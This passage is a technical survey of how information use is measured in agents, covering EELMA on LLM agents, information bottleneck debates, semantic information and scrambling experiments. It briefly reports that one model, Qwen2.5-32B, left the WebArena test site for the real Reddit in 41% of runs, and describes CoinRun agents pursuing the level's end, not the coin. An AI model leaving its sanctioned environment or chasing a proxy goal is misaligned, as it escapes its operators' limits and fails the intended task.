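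Song and colleagues had a small language model rephrase the positions in two games. In a grid game with boxes, the average estimate from counting fell from 0.134 bits to 0.011 bits. In the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between rods, it fell from 0.295 bits to 0.082 bits.

Their own method, EELMA, replaces each text with a short list of numbers that should be similar for texts with the same meaning:

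1. A pretrained text encoder converts the current observation, the action and a later observation into numbers. A small trainable network then reduces each of them to 32 numbers.
2. A critic scores how well the later observation fits the current one. It gives a second score that also takes the action into account.
3. InfoNCE trains both scores, with later observations from other runs as the false matches.
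4. The estimate is the average of the second score minus the first.

The subtraction should leave only what the action adds. If the current page already makes the next page predictable, both scores are high and the difference is small. But each score can be off by an amount that depends on the observation and the action, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that these offsets may not cancel when the batch is finite or training is imperfect. InfoNCE gives a lower bound on each quantity, but the difference between two lower bounds can be higher or lower than the true difference.

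In a test on 800 runs by language model agents, EELMA's estimates had a rank correlation across states of between 0.80 and 0.94 with values counted from the games' underlying positions. Rank correlation compares the order of the values, not their size. The average estimate was 0.149 bits in the grid game, where counting gave 0.134, and 0.223 bits in the Tower of Hanoi, where counting gave 0.295.

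With paraphrased observations, the typical error per state in the grid game was 0.048 bits for EELMA and 0.302 for counting. For the Tower of Hanoi, the main results put EELMA's root-mean-square error on paraphrases at 0.127 bits, but in an appendix its average estimate fell to 0.025 bits, 0.27 below the value from the original positions. These figures contradict each other if they cover the same states with the same weights, because the average error cannot exceed the root-mean-square error. According to the appendix, EELMA handles paraphrases only partially, and less well in this game.

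The paraphrases may be part of the problem. One paraphrase of a four-disk tower lists the disks as "quadruple", "third", "pair" and "first". If a paraphrase loses a disk's position, no encoder can recover that position from the text.

The choice of encoder and how much of it was trained also affected the error. In the paraphrased grid game, the typical error was 0.107 bits when the encoder stayed fixed and 0.056 bits when a small add-on to it was also trained. Training more of the encoder made the method collapse. The smallest of three encoders had the lowest error, 0.034 bits, which is still a quarter of the average value being measured.

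### Influence on websites and tools

Song and colleagues also applied EELMA to WebArena, a test in which agents carry out tasks on copies of real websites. They compared four language models on four kinds of site. On three kinds of site, models with higher estimates tended to earn more reward, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. The shopping site did not show this relationship, perhaps because its tasks also required reasoning about prices. Across all 16 combinations of model and site, the correlation was only 0.39, but simpler measures, such as the variety of pages visited, had lower correlations.

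The reward in these comparisons favours short routes. On the copy of Reddit, OpenAI's o3 completed 17% of its tasks and GPT-4o completed 14%, but GPT-4o took fewer steps and so earned more discounted reward. EELMA estimated 0.39 bits for o3 and 0.71 for GPT-4o, which is the reverse of their order by success rate.

Another model, Qwen2.5-32B, had a fairly high estimate on Reddit tasks even though it did poorly on them. It left the test site in 41% of its runs, often for the real Reddit. Its actions influenced which pages it reached, but those pages did not help with the task.

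Something similar happened on τ-bench, where agents use software tools to help customers. In the airline tasks, the estimate and the reward both rose with model size, the estimate from 0.59 to 0.74 bits. In the retail tasks, where the models passed only 3% to 7% of the tests, the smaller models had higher estimates. They invented many kinds of invalid tool calls, and each kind produced a different error message.

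Influence was more informative when the agent was logging in. In a modified shopping site, the agent had to find a password and log in before it could start. Estimated influence averaged 0.268 bits for typing valid login details and −0.094 bits for invalid attempts. The true value cannot be negative, so the average for invalid attempts was off by at least 0.094 bits, about a quarter of the gap between the two groups.

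The same encoder could help estimate how much an agent's actions depend on the text it reads. But it can miss small differences in wording that matter to the agent. For example, it may produce similar numbers for "cancel the order unless it has shipped" and "cancel the order if it has shipped", which call for opposite actions.

### Compressed robot demonstrations

Robot recordings pose the same problem with images. In *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators* (2025), Hejna and colleagues looked for the best demonstrations in small collections, often of only 50 to 300. They trained one variational autoencoder to compress states and another to compress short sequences of actions. These networks learn to rebuild their input from a few roughly normally distributed numbers. This makes distances between the compressed states more meaningful than distances between raw pixels.

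The program then applies the KSG nearest-neighbour estimator to the compressed data, calculates how much each state-action pair contributes to the estimate, and averages the contributions over each demonstration. It leaves out the constant terms of the KSG formula and limits extreme values. The results rank the demonstrations but do not measure information in bits.

One benchmark described the state in the same simulated tasks in two ways, using either the simulator's information about the objects or camera images. InfoNCE and MINE ranked demonstrations acceptably with the simulator's variables and much worse with images. The nearest-neighbour method on compressed images agreed better with human quality ratings and varied less between training runs.

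The rankings also helped with training. On a task of moving a can between bins, using the rankings to select demonstrations raised the trained robot's success by more than 10% over using all of them. When a real robot had to put a pen in a cup, training on all the demonstrations worked slightly better than training on the selected half, which did much better than a random half.

A high score does not mean that an action matters for the goal. Long pauses can score highly because doing nothing is easy to predict. When skilled operators picked up a part, the scores were highest while the arm moved freely and lowest around the grasp, because the exact moment for closing the gripper is hard to predict. Removing low-scoring steps would therefore have removed the grasp, which is essential to the task, so the method keeps or removes whole demonstrations.

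### Histories that lead to the same belief

An agent with memory can act on everything it has seen and done. Treating each possible history as a separate state quickly becomes impractical, but many histories are equivalent. Suppose a lamp is red or green for a whole episode, with equal probability, and a faulty sensor reports the right colour 90% of the time. After ten readings there are 1,024 possible histories. The probability that the lamp is red depends only on how many readings were red, so these histories fall into 11 groups.

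Marzen (2025), in *Resource-rational reinforcement learning and sensorimotor causal states, and resource-rational maximiners*, groups histories that imply the same probabilities for the current state of the world and calls these groups sensorimotor causal states. Susanne Still's original version instead groups histories by the future observations they predict.

Marzen considers an agent that stores something about its history in a memory, M, and chooses its action from M alone. The agent maximizes

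reward − β I(M;A) − λ I(history;M)

where β and λ are the prices of a bit passed from memory to action and of a bit stored in memory. Her proof that causal states can replace full histories starts by splitting the stored bits:

I(history;M) = I(causal state;M) + I(history;M | causal state)

The last term covers details of the history that give no further information about the world, such as the order of the ten readings. A memory that depends only on the causal state avoids this term and achieves the same reward. In the lamp example, such a memory needs at most log₂ 11 = 3.46 bits instead of 10.

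The result applies only to the best possible agent. A robot that gives extra weight to the latest reading acts on information beyond the causal state. Replacing its history with the causal state would hide this dependence and undercount the bits the robot uses.

Causal states are also hard to calculate. There are usually infinitely many of them, and Marzen's algorithm approximates them with a grid that becomes too large even for simple problems. Her numerical example avoids the difficulty by describing the world with one number that the agent observes almost perfectly, so the history hardly matters.

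### Grouping states and actions by value

Causal states keep everything that helps predict the world, whether or not it matters for the reward. A description can be much smaller if it only has to support good decisions.

Larsson, Braun and Tsiotras (2017), in *Hierarchical State Abstractions for Decision-Making Problems with Computational Constraints*, let the agent choose how coarsely to describe its state. Their agent crossed a 4 × 4 grid with obstacles and could switch to a coarser map on which each block of four squares was a single state. When allowed many bits, it stayed on the fine map, and as the limit was lowered it began to plan on the coarse one. The preference for the coarse map is partly built in, because the agent loses 0.55 points per move on the fine map and 0.15 on the coarse one. Larsson and colleagues also kept the weights of the states fixed in their Blahut-Arimoto updates,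 although the agent's choices change which states it visits.

In *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026), Fernando Rosas groups state-action pairs instead of states alone. For example, a walker has to move its right leg when standing on its left, and its left leg when standing on its right. The commands differ, but both move the free leg forward, so the two pairs can share a group.

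The method measures the distance between two state-action pairs as the difference between their immediate rewards plus a discounted distance between the states they lead to. The distance between states depends on later rewards, so two pairs are at distance zero only if they have equivalent consequences. A generalised Blahut-Arimoto algorithm then groups the pairs to keep this distance small for a given number of bits. The total number of bits is the number about the state plus the number of further bits about the action once the state's group is known.

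The agent starts with coarse groups and makes them finer during planning. Rosas proves that the error in the calculated values is at most

(planning error + grouping error) / (1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor. Once the planning error is smaller than the grouping error, more planning with the same groups brings little improvement, so the program refines them. The proof uses the worst grouping error over all states. The experiments use the average error instead, so the guarantee does not strictly apply to them.

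Rosas tested three standard tasks and recorded how much information remained when the policy first became optimal. The results, converted to bits, were:

| Task | State bits kept | Action bits kept | Effective share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Rooms: walk to a goal in one of four rooms | 7.26 of 8.70 | 1.79 of 2.00 | 32% |
| Taxi: collect and deliver a passenger | 8.38 of 8.97 | 0.52 of 2.58 | 16% |
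| DoorKey: fetch a key, open a door, reach a goal | 6.44 of 7.86 | 0.84 of 2.32 | 13% |

Merging only pairs with exactly equivalent consequences would have kept 95%, 33% and 20% of the pairs. The split also depends on the structure of the tasks. In Taxi, for example, picking up and dropping off a passenger are useful only in a few places, so most of the reduction comes from the actions.

These numbers are much larger than the bits a policy needs for each decision. Four Rooms has four moves, so an action can carry at most 2 bits about the state, but the grouping keeps 7.26 bits. A planner has to estimate the consequences of many pairs, including bad ones, before it can choose. The numbers are not minimums, because the program tried only five levels of detail per task and gave equal weight to every pair, including those a good policy never visits.

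To study larger problems, Rosas used a ring of two to seven computers that can fail and affect their neighbours. At each step, the agent can restart one computer or do nothing. The share of information needed for 99% of the full reward fell as the ring grew. The groups mainly reflected local patterns, such as how many neighbouring machines were down. The largest ring has 128 states and 8 actions, or 1,024 state-action pairs, so the trend is weak evidence about images. In every experiment, the program was also given all the rewards and transition probabilities in advance.

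### Descriptions that presuppose the goal

On the nine squares, the smallest description of the state that allows a perfect policy with 0.5 bits has three values: "only right is good", "only up is good" and "both are good". This description keeps only what matters for the goal and gives the correct requirement, but we can only write it down if we know the best actions on every square.

*Task-Driven Estimation and Control via Information Bottlenecks* (2018) describes a method that looks for a "sketch" of the state with as few bits as possible while keeping the task's cost function below a limit. For a single decision, the action itself could serve as the sketch, so the smallest number of bits in the sketch equals the number the task requires. Finding the description is then the same calculation as finding the answer. This is fine if the rewards are correct, but the description does not make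 the problem easier.

A description based on the goal can be misleading when estimating the information a policy uses. The three values above leave out the wallpaper because the task does not need it, so they cannot show how the wallpaper robot responds to it. The description can also omit information the agent needs if the designer gets the goal wrong, for example if red wallpaper marks a wet floor and the reward function leaves this out.

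Learning a description without the reward avoids the circularity but can lose information the agent needs to reach the reward. *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?* (2021) gives an example in which features keep as much information as possible about how states predict later states. Averaged over actions, two states lead to the same next states equally often, so the features can merge them without losing any of this information. But the agent needs a different action in each state to reach the reward. With the two states merged, the best policy found earned 0.5 instead of 1.

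Causal states are a compromise, since they require a model of the world but not of the goal. They keep everything needed to predict the world, which is often more than the task requires. *Self-Certification of Representation Adequacy* (2026) distinguishes being sufficient for prediction from preserving the best performance on a particular task. It also cites earlier statistical tests of candidate descriptions, including Jong and Stone's 2005 method for finding variables that an agent can ignore and still behave optimally.

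When measuring a trained policy, one can start from a broad description that does not depend on the goal and then remove variables. The difference in bits has a direct meaning:

I(square, wallpaper; A) − I(square; A) = I(wallpaper; A | square)

For the wallpaper robot, this is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 bits, the information its moves carry about the wallpaper beyond what the square explains. We can measure this information without knowing the task, but we still need to know the task to decide that the information is irrelevant.

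## Information a network contains and information it uses

Suppose a cleaning robot leaves its charger when its light sensor detects daylight and returns when it gets dark. A clock on the wall shows "day" or "night", but the robot cannot read it. If it is light half the time and the clock agrees with the daylight 95% of the time, the robot's actions carry 1 − H(0.05) = 0.71 bits about the clock. The clock has no effect on the robot, and they are correlated only because both follow the daylight.

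Conditional information can reveal that the robot uses the daylight and not the clock, if the recording includes the daylight. Once the daylight is known, the clock carries no further information about the robot's actions. But this method fails if the clock and the daylight always agree. A robot that reads only the clock then produces the same recordings as a robot that reads only the light, so no estimator can tell them apart, however many recordings there are. For both robots, each variable carries 1 bit about the actions, and neither adds information once the other is known.

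A researcher can tell them apart with an intervention, which is a deliberate change to one part of a system. If the researcher puts the clock forward by 12 hours, only the robot that reads it will change its behaviour.

*Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) also describes a way to measure this influence in bits. We cut a connection, feed the receiving end a random signal in which each value is as frequent as in the original, and take the KL divergence between the joint distributions before and after the cut. Before the cut, the first robot's action always matches the daylight, and each of the two matching combinations has probability ½. Afterwards, all four combinations of daylight and action have probability ¼, so the connection from the light sensor has a strength of log₂(½ ÷ ¼) = 1 bit. The clock has no connection to the action, so its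 strength is zero.

Recordings can also fail to show an influence that exists. Transfer entropy measures how much one process's past helps predict another's next state, beyond what the second process's own past provides. *Quantifying causal influences* (2012) shows that it can be zero even when two variables strongly influence each other. For example, if two lamps each copy the colour the other had one step earlier, each lamp's colour always matches its own colour two steps earlier, so the other lamp seems to add nothing to the prediction.

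### What a layer contains

Once training has fixed a neural network's weights, a layer's output T is usually an exact function of the input X. The mutual information between X and T is then uninformative as a measure of how much the layer contains about the input.

*Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes two cases. If the input is continuous and the layer's output varies continuously with it, I(X;T), the mutual information between the input and the layer's output, is infinite. For example, if a neuron outputs one thousandth of a pixel's brightness, each further decimal place of the output gives another 3.32 bits about the brightness, without limit. If the input is one of a finite set of pictures, I(X;T) equals the entropy of the input for almost any choice of weights, as long as the neurons' activation function always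 increases. With 4,096 equally likely pictures, every such layer contains 12 bits about the input, both before and after training.

A choice among four moves can carry at most 2 bits about the picture, even if the layer just before it contains all 12 bits. The layer's information is an upper limit on what the action uses, but it is too high to be much help.

Many studies get smaller numbers by sorting each neuron's output into bins and measuring the information in the bin labels. Take a neuron that outputs tanh(wx), an S-shaped function between −1 and 1, for the four equally likely inputs −3, −1, 1 and 3. The output always identifies the input, so the true information is 2 bits. The binned values are:

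| Weight w | Outputs | Bins of 0.5 | Bins of 0.1 | Bins of 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±0.762, ±0.995 | 1 bit | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| 5 | ±0.9999, ±1.0000 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 2 bits |

Raising the weight from 1 to 5 moves the outputs closer together, so an estimate with bins of 0.1 drops by one bit even though no information has been destroyed. *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (2020) describes the same effect for whole layers. If the bins are wider than the gaps between pictures of the same class but narrower than the gaps between classes, the estimate counts classes. If the bins are wider than both, it falls close to zero.

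Noise inside the network makes the quantity meaningful. Suppose the neuron adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to its output. At w = 1 the closest outputs are 0.23 apart, or 23 standard deviations, so the information is still almost exactly 2 bits. At w = 5 they are only 0.0001 apart, so the noise hides the difference and 1 bit remains. The loss is now real because later layers also receive the noisy output.

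Goldfeld and colleagues added such noise to every hidden neuron during both training and operation. On the MNIST handwritten digits, a network without noise made 50 errors on average and one with a noise level of 0.1 made 51. At 0.2 the number rose to 86, and at 0.5 to 2,200. A little noise therefore barely affects accuracy, but the number of bits still depends on the noise level and describes the noisy network instead of the original. Estimating it also takes a lot of computation. For one plot, their theorem required 4 billion samples, but they used 4 million after checking that more made no difference.

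### The dispute over compression

These technicalities became important because of a theory about why deep networks work. In 2017 Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby plotted the information in each layer of small networks during training. They saw the layers gain information about the correct label in a short phase, then lose information about the input in a long one. They proposed that this compression helps networks handle new data.

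Andrew Saxe and colleagues soon reported that the result depended on the activation function. As *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) recounts, networks with tanh neurons compressed, while networks with ReLU neurons, which set negative values to zero, did not compress but still did well on new data. Goldfeld and colleagues pointed out that the true information in the tanh networks could not have changed. The binned estimates had detected clustering, as pictures of the same class moved closer together inside the network. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) concludes that such estimates reflect the estimator and the data set more than the true mutual information, though they do capture something real about the geometry.

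One solution is to study networks whose neurons take few values. Ordinary computer arithmetic is also discrete, but so fine-grained that every input in a data set typically produces a different pattern of neuron values, and the entropy of these patterns is the logarithm of the number of inputs. *Information Bottleneck* (2021) therefore used low-precision networks, for which one can calculate the information exactly on a given data set.

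In *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, Nothnagel and Geiger (2026) warn that even when neurons are only on or off, a data set may be too small to represent the source it was drawn from. A layer of 20 such neurons has about a million possible patterns, so an estimate from N pictures can reach its upper limit of log₂ N bits. By their criterion, 10,000 pictures are enough for a layer of about ten neurons. Some earlier studies fell far short of this criterion. For a layer of eight neurons with 8-bit values, a reliable estimate could take 10³⁵ samples.

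Within the reliable range, Nothnagel and Geiger trained 375 networks on four data sets. Compression was common, and in most experiments the final information was at least 25% below its peak. But compression was not consistently linked to accuracy. In 12 of 19 comparisons, more information in a layer was associated with significantly higher accuracy, although two of these involved layers too wide for a reliable estimate. In four comparisons the relationship was reversed. Nothnagel and Geiger suggest that a layer can lose information either because it has discarded irrelevant detail or because the network has failed to learn the task.

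Compression occurs in some networks, but it is not a general explanation of why they handle new data well. Researchers also widely agree that the measurements depend on the method. *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) states that finite values in such plots generally require an extra choice, such as a bin width or a noise level.

Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, train a simple decoder to reconstruct a layer's input from its output and report the share of the variance it recovers. In seven of the nine image-recognition networks they studied, this share fell from about 100% in the first layer to between 10% and 40% in the last, counting only layers whose filters cover more than one pixel. The result depends on the decoder, and a more powerful one often recovers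 more. This dependence can be useful for estimating what information an agent uses, because the layers that follow are also a decoder of limited power. Unlike those layers, however, the simple decoder is trained to reconstruct the input, so it favors the parts that vary most, while the agent's actions may depend on a part that varies little.

### Actors and critics

Many agents learn with two networks. The actor chooses actions, and the critic, which is needed only for training, predicts future reward. The two can share their early layers or have separate ones. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) measures what information these layers contain in each case.

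A robot that accepts or rejects parts on an assembly line illustrates the difference. The actor's layers need to distinguish only two cases, a good part and a defective one. The critic's prediction depends on how many parts are left, so its layers have to distinguish many more cases. But the best critic's layers can leave out whether the current part is defective, and the right action can't be chosen without that information.

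Their main experiments used Procgen, a set of 16 video games that generate new levels automatically. The agents saw colour images of 64 × 64 pixels, chose among 15 actions and trained on 200 levels per game. After training, Garcin and colleagues took 4,096 time steps and applied the KSG nearest-neighbour estimator with k = 3. For a standard algorithm called PPO, separating the two networks changed the estimates as follows, compared with shared layers:

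| What the layers contain information about | Actor | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| Future reward | +37% | +41% |
| The action taken between two successive steps | +23% | −48% |
| The layers' own output at the next step | −96% | +324% |

This pattern matches the assembly line example. The actor specialised in information that distinguishes actions, and the critic in information about the current level and what would happen next. Results were similar for two related algorithms and for simulated robots with videos playing in the background. Agents with separate actor and critic networks also outperformed agents with a shared network that had four times as many parameters.

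The increase in the actor's information about future reward is surprising, because the separate actor was not trained to predict reward. Garcin and colleagues traced the increase to the images the agent received. Whether or not the actor shared layers with the critic, its layers extracted about 90% of the reward information in the images, but the images contained more of that information when the networks were separate. During training, the critic had influenced which situations the agent sought out, and therefore which images it received.

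The percentages are better evidence of how the networks organise information than of how many bits they contain. The layers are exact functions of the image, so an estimate based on distances between points depends partly on how the network spaces those points, as an estimate based on bins does. Garcin and colleagues got broadly the same results with other values of k and other distance measures, but those estimates also depend on spacing. They also report that the estimated information was sometimes lower for the images than for the layers computed from them, which is impossible for the true values.

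We also can't tell from the measurements what information the actor uses. By these estimates, the separate actor's layers still contained about half of the available information about which level the agent was in, but its actions might depend on all, some or none of that information.

### Scrambling what an agent knows

*Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics* (Kolchinsky and Wolpert, 2018) defines semantic information as the part of a system's information about its environment that it needs to survive. This is a definition of information use based on intervention, because finding semantic information requires scrambling the connection between the system and its environment and checking whether the system becomes less able to survive.

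They give the example of birds that have hidden food in a forest and remember where. Moving each bird to a random forest doesn't change its brain or the forests, but its memories no longer match where food is hidden, so more birds starve. Moving rocks between fields makes almost no difference to how long the rocks last.

Complete scrambling measures how valuable the information is, but not how much of it matters. Suppose an animal has 1 bit about which of two places contains food and 1,000 bits about things that make no difference to it. Scrambling everything removes 1,001 bits and does harm, although only one of the bits was important. Kolchinsky and Wolpert therefore also scramble selectively. They choose a function φ that groups states of the environment together, and replace the system's response to each state with its average response to the group:

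p̂(x|y) = p(x|φ(y))

Here x is the state of the system and y the state of the environment. When environment states are grouped, the system can no longer distinguish states within a group. The amount of semantic information is the smallest mutual information between x and y that any such grouping leaves without changing the system's viability, a measure of how well it survives. Viability is defined as the negative of the entropy of the system's states at a later time, because a living thing stays within a narrower range of states than a dead one.

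In one worked example, food is equally likely to lie in any of five places in a row, and an agent in the middle knows exactly where it is. The agent therefore has log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits of information about its location. It can eat anything within one place of itself, so it doesn't need to distinguish the three central places. Grouping them leaves probabilities of 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5, whose entropy is 1.37 bits. The agent survives just as well with this coarser information, so the remaining 0.95 bits are irrelevant to its survival.

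Information can also harm an agent. If an agent uses information about where food is to move away from it, scrambling that information helps the agent survive. Kolchinsky and Wolpert say such information has negative value, though the number of bits is still positive.

They argue that survival is a more natural goal than a reward that an outsider assigns, since nearly every goal requires continuing to exist. But they acknowledge that the scientist still chooses the measure of viability, the time scale, and what counts as the system.

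### The forager experiment

Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents*, tested the idea on a simulated forager. The forager moves in a straight line at constant speed and burns fuel at a constant rate. It detects food within a distance of 4 and eats any within a distance of 1. When it detects an item, it turns towards the item and keeps going in that direction until it has eaten something. Each item refills a tenth of its tank, and the forager dies when the tank is empty. The world is a 100 by 100 square containing about 1,000 items, which appear and decay at random.

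The scrambling consists of noise in the forager's sense of direction. At noise level η, the direction is off by a random angle of up to 180° × η to either side. The forager then gets

log₂(1/η) bits

about the direction of the food each time it detects an item. At η = 1 the direction is completely random and carries 0 bits. At η = ½ it carries 1 bit. A perfect sensor would give infinitely many bits, for the same reason that a continuous layer contains infinitely many.

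Sowinski and colleagues simulated 200 noise levels, half of them evenly spaced between 0 and 0.15 and the rest spaced logarithmically up to 1. At each level they ran 10,000 foragers, each starting with a half-full tank, and used their average lifetime as the measure of viability. The two million runs took about 8,000 hours of processor time.

Adding noise to a perfect sensor barely changed the average lifetime at first. Beyond a critical noise level, the average lifetime dropped steeply, and each bit of information lost near that level shortened it more than a bit lost anywhere else.

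Geometry explains where the threshold lies. A forager that detects food at distance 4 will still pass within distance 1 of it if its direction is off by no more than 14.5°, the angle whose sine is ¼. The critical noise level is therefore

η = 14.5° ÷ 180° = 0.080,

which corresponds to log₂(1 ÷ 0.080) = 3.64 bits. With less noise the forager reaches every item it aims at, unless the item decays first. It only takes a slightly longer route, and by the approximate bound that Sowinski and colleagues derive, this shortens its life by at most about 4%. With more noise it sometimes misses.

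The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two distances. It stayed the same, though the height of the plateau changed, when Sowinski and colleagues changed the forager's speed, used the median lifetime or other percentiles instead of the average, or had the forager wander at random while searching.

The experiment found the 3.64-bit threshold for one kind of noise, but the forager could live equally long on fewer bits. Food at distance 2 is easier to hit because the direction can be off by up to 30°, which takes only log₂ 6 = 2.58 bits. Noise that grew as the food got closer would therefore remove more information without causing any misses.

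### Scrambling a trained policy

The same method can be adapted to a trained policy by measuring reward instead of survival. Neither group tested this version, which would work as follows:

1. Run the policy normally, store its observations and measure the average reward.
2. Choose a grouping of the states, for example by the robot's square but not the wallpaper.
3. Run the policy again. At each step, replace its observation with a stored one from a random state in the same group.
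4. Measure the reward again, and calculate how many bits the actions now carry about the state.
5. Try other groupings and look for the fewest bits without a loss of reward.

For the robots on the nine squares, we can work out the result by hand:

| Robot | Bits used | Fewest bits left without losing reward | Bits the task requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bumper | 0.811 | 0.811 | 0.5 |
| Coin-tossing | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
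| Wallpaper | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Showing the wallpaper robot images with the right square but random wallpaper makes it act like the coin-tossing robot, so half of its information was irrelevant to the reward. The bumper robot can't lose any bits this way, because any grouping that makes its actions depend less on the state would also make it go up on some squares in the top row. A different policy could do the task with 0.5 bits.

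For a single decision, the number in the middle column always lies between the other two. Averaging a policy's responses within a group cannot add information, and the averaged policy still earns the required reward. In a task with several steps, scrambling also changes which states the agent visits, so the number of bits may rise.

One also has to decide how small a loss of reward to ignore. With a success rate near 90%, two sets of 10,000 independent runs can differ by about 0.8 percentage points by chance. Ignoring a loss of about this size could hide most of the information that matters, as in the cell colony.

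### Where scrambling can mislead

Kolchinsky and Wolpert do not claim there is one best way to scramble. Even if only groupings of states count, eight squares can be grouped in 4,140 ways, and adding two possible wallpaper colours raises the number to about 10 billion. With camera images, one can try only a few groupings. For a single decision, any grouping that leaves the reward unchanged gives a valid upper bound on the semantic information, but an untried grouping may always give a tighter one.

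A scrambled input may also be unlike anything the network has seen before. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) describes an agent trained to play Pong, a video game in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth. The agent easily beat its opponent but could not return the ball once the opponent's paddle was invisible. It may have been using the paddle to locate the ball, since the opponent follows the ball up and down. *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) suggests the same for agents trained against an opponent that always tracks the ball. But the agent might also have failed only because no image in training had a missing paddle.

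A fairer test would leave the paddle visible and move it to a position from another moment of the game. This keeps each object's appearance normal and breaks only the correlation. A similar change worked well in the game CoinRun, where the coin was always at the end of the level during training. When researchers put the coin elsewhere, agents ran past it to the end, which showed that they had learned to reach the end instead of the coin. But if two features never separate in training, every image that separates them is new to the network. For an agent with memory, even familiar images can form an unfamiliar sequence, such as wallpaper that changes colour at every step.

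Redundant features create the opposite problem, because scrambling one of them may have no effect. Suppose a robot has three light sensors that always agree, and it follows the majority. Replacing any one sensor's signal with random values changes nothing, since the other two still form a majority, so each sensor seems irrelevant when tested alone. Scrambling two sensors lowers the share of correct actions to 75%, and scrambling all three lowers it to 50%. Cutting connections one at a time to measure their effects gives the same misleading zeros. Kolchinsky and Wolpert treat redundancy as a property to look for. In their approach, if several different groupings leave the same smallest number of bits, the system has more than one sufficient source.

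Memory can also be a redundant source. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) mapped how strongly each part of the Pong screen affected a network that won over 95% of its games. As the ball approached, the network responded almost entirely to its own paddle and hardly at all to the ball. According to the paper, the ball moves predictably, so the agent doesn't need to look at it in every frame. Changing the ball in a single frame can therefore have little effect even when the agent depends on it.

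### The causes of a single action

All these quantities are averages over many situations, but Juel, Comolatti and colleagues (2019), in *When is an action caused from within?*, looked for the causes of individual actions. They studied simulated animals whose brains had at most two sensors, four hidden nodes and two motor nodes, each either on or off. The animal moved left or right to catch falling blocks of some sizes and avoid others. Even in the easiest version of the task, it needed some memory to detect which way a block was drifting.

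For each combination of sensors and hidden nodes one step before the action, the method measures how much more probable the nodes' actual state becomes once the motor's state is known, compared with treating the parts separately. The logarithm of this ratio is the causal strength in bits, and the strongest combination counts as the cause. In one example, an animal moved right at step 15. One sensor and one hidden node together had caused its first motor to be off, with a strength of 1.415 bits (a ratio of 2.67).

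The other sensor had direct connections to both motors but was not part of any cause at that step. When the same animal moved right again at step 32, that sensor did contribute. An average such as I(S;A) cannot show that the same action had different causes at different times.

Juel and colleagues evolved 50 populations for 30,000 generations in each of three conditions. The baseline had two block sizes and two sensors, the second condition had only one sensor, and the third had four block sizes. With one sensor, the hidden nodes accounted for a larger share of the direct causes, as expected if memory has to replace the missing sensor. When they traced the causes of those causes back up to 15 steps, the chains were longer and stronger in both harder conditions. For the one-sensor condition, these comparisons include only the 11 populations that succeeded in at least 80% of trials, so they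 don't describe typical animals.

The analysis requires the probability of every transition between states of the brain. A brain with eight nodes has 256 states, while a network with 300 on-off neurons would have about 10⁹⁰. The number of combinations that could be a cause grows just as fast. The causal strengths also don't depend on success, so a sensor can be a strong cause of a move that doesn't affect whether the animal catches the block.

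## Where the agent ends and the environment begins

The simulated animals that caught falling blocks had a clear boundary, because their designers gave them one or two sensors and two motors. Many agents have no such boundary. A researcher can count the file where an agent keeps notes, the body it steers or the search tool it calls as part of the agent or as part of its environment. This choice changes the number of bits even though the system stays the same.

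### Four bits in a file

Suppose an agent sees a cue that has 16 equally likely values and so carries 4 bits of information. It writes the value in a file and clears its memory. An hour later it reads the file and takes the one action, out of 16, that matches the value.

| | File inside the agent | File outside the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Bits that enter with the cue | 4 | 4 |
| Bits that leave when the agent writes | 0 | 4 |
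| Bits that enter when the agent reads | 0 | 4 |
| Bits the agent holds in between | 4 | 0 |

If the file is part of the agent, 4 bits enter the agent, but if it is part of the environment, adding up the steps gives 8 because the same 4 bits enter twice.

Directed information is 4 bits for both boundaries, because the entry in the file already determines the final action. The two results agree only if the file is never corrupted. If a disk error replaces the entry with one of the other 15 values in 10% of runs, the final action carries 3.14 bits about the cue, as it did for the robot that opened the right drawer 90% of the time. This is the directed information with the file inside the agent, where the error counts as the agent's own forgetting. With the file outside, the error is new information from the environment, so writing contributes 4 bits and reading another 0.86, for a total of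 4.86 bits.

In *Tracking Information Flow through the Environment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv put a random value in a simulated agent's memory, let the agent move around a grid, and erased the memory at step 15. At step 30 they measured how many bits of the original value the memory contained again. The agent could sense the direction of a signal source but could not leave marks on the grid. The evolved controllers stored information in the agent's position and recovered some of it from the direction of the source. Klyubin and colleagues count the position as part of the outside world, but if we count it as part of the agent, the information never left the agent.

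In another experiment, one agent pushed a box and a second agent later sensed where the box was. At most 1 bit passed between them when the first agent started from a random place, and more when it always started at the source. If we treat the two agents and the box as one system, the box is that system's memory.

### Camera encoders

Many agents compress an image before they choose an action. Suppose an image shows 30 independent yes-or-no features, and an encoder passes 5 of them to the policy. The agent has 30 bits available if we count the encoder as part of the agent, but only 5 if we count it as part of the environment.

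The used information is the same in both cases if the encoder adds no noise, because the move depends on the image only through the code. With a noisy encoder, the two amounts differ. For example, if the encoder flips a one-bit code 10% of the time and the move always follows the code, the move carries 1 bit of information about the code but only 0.531 bits about the image.

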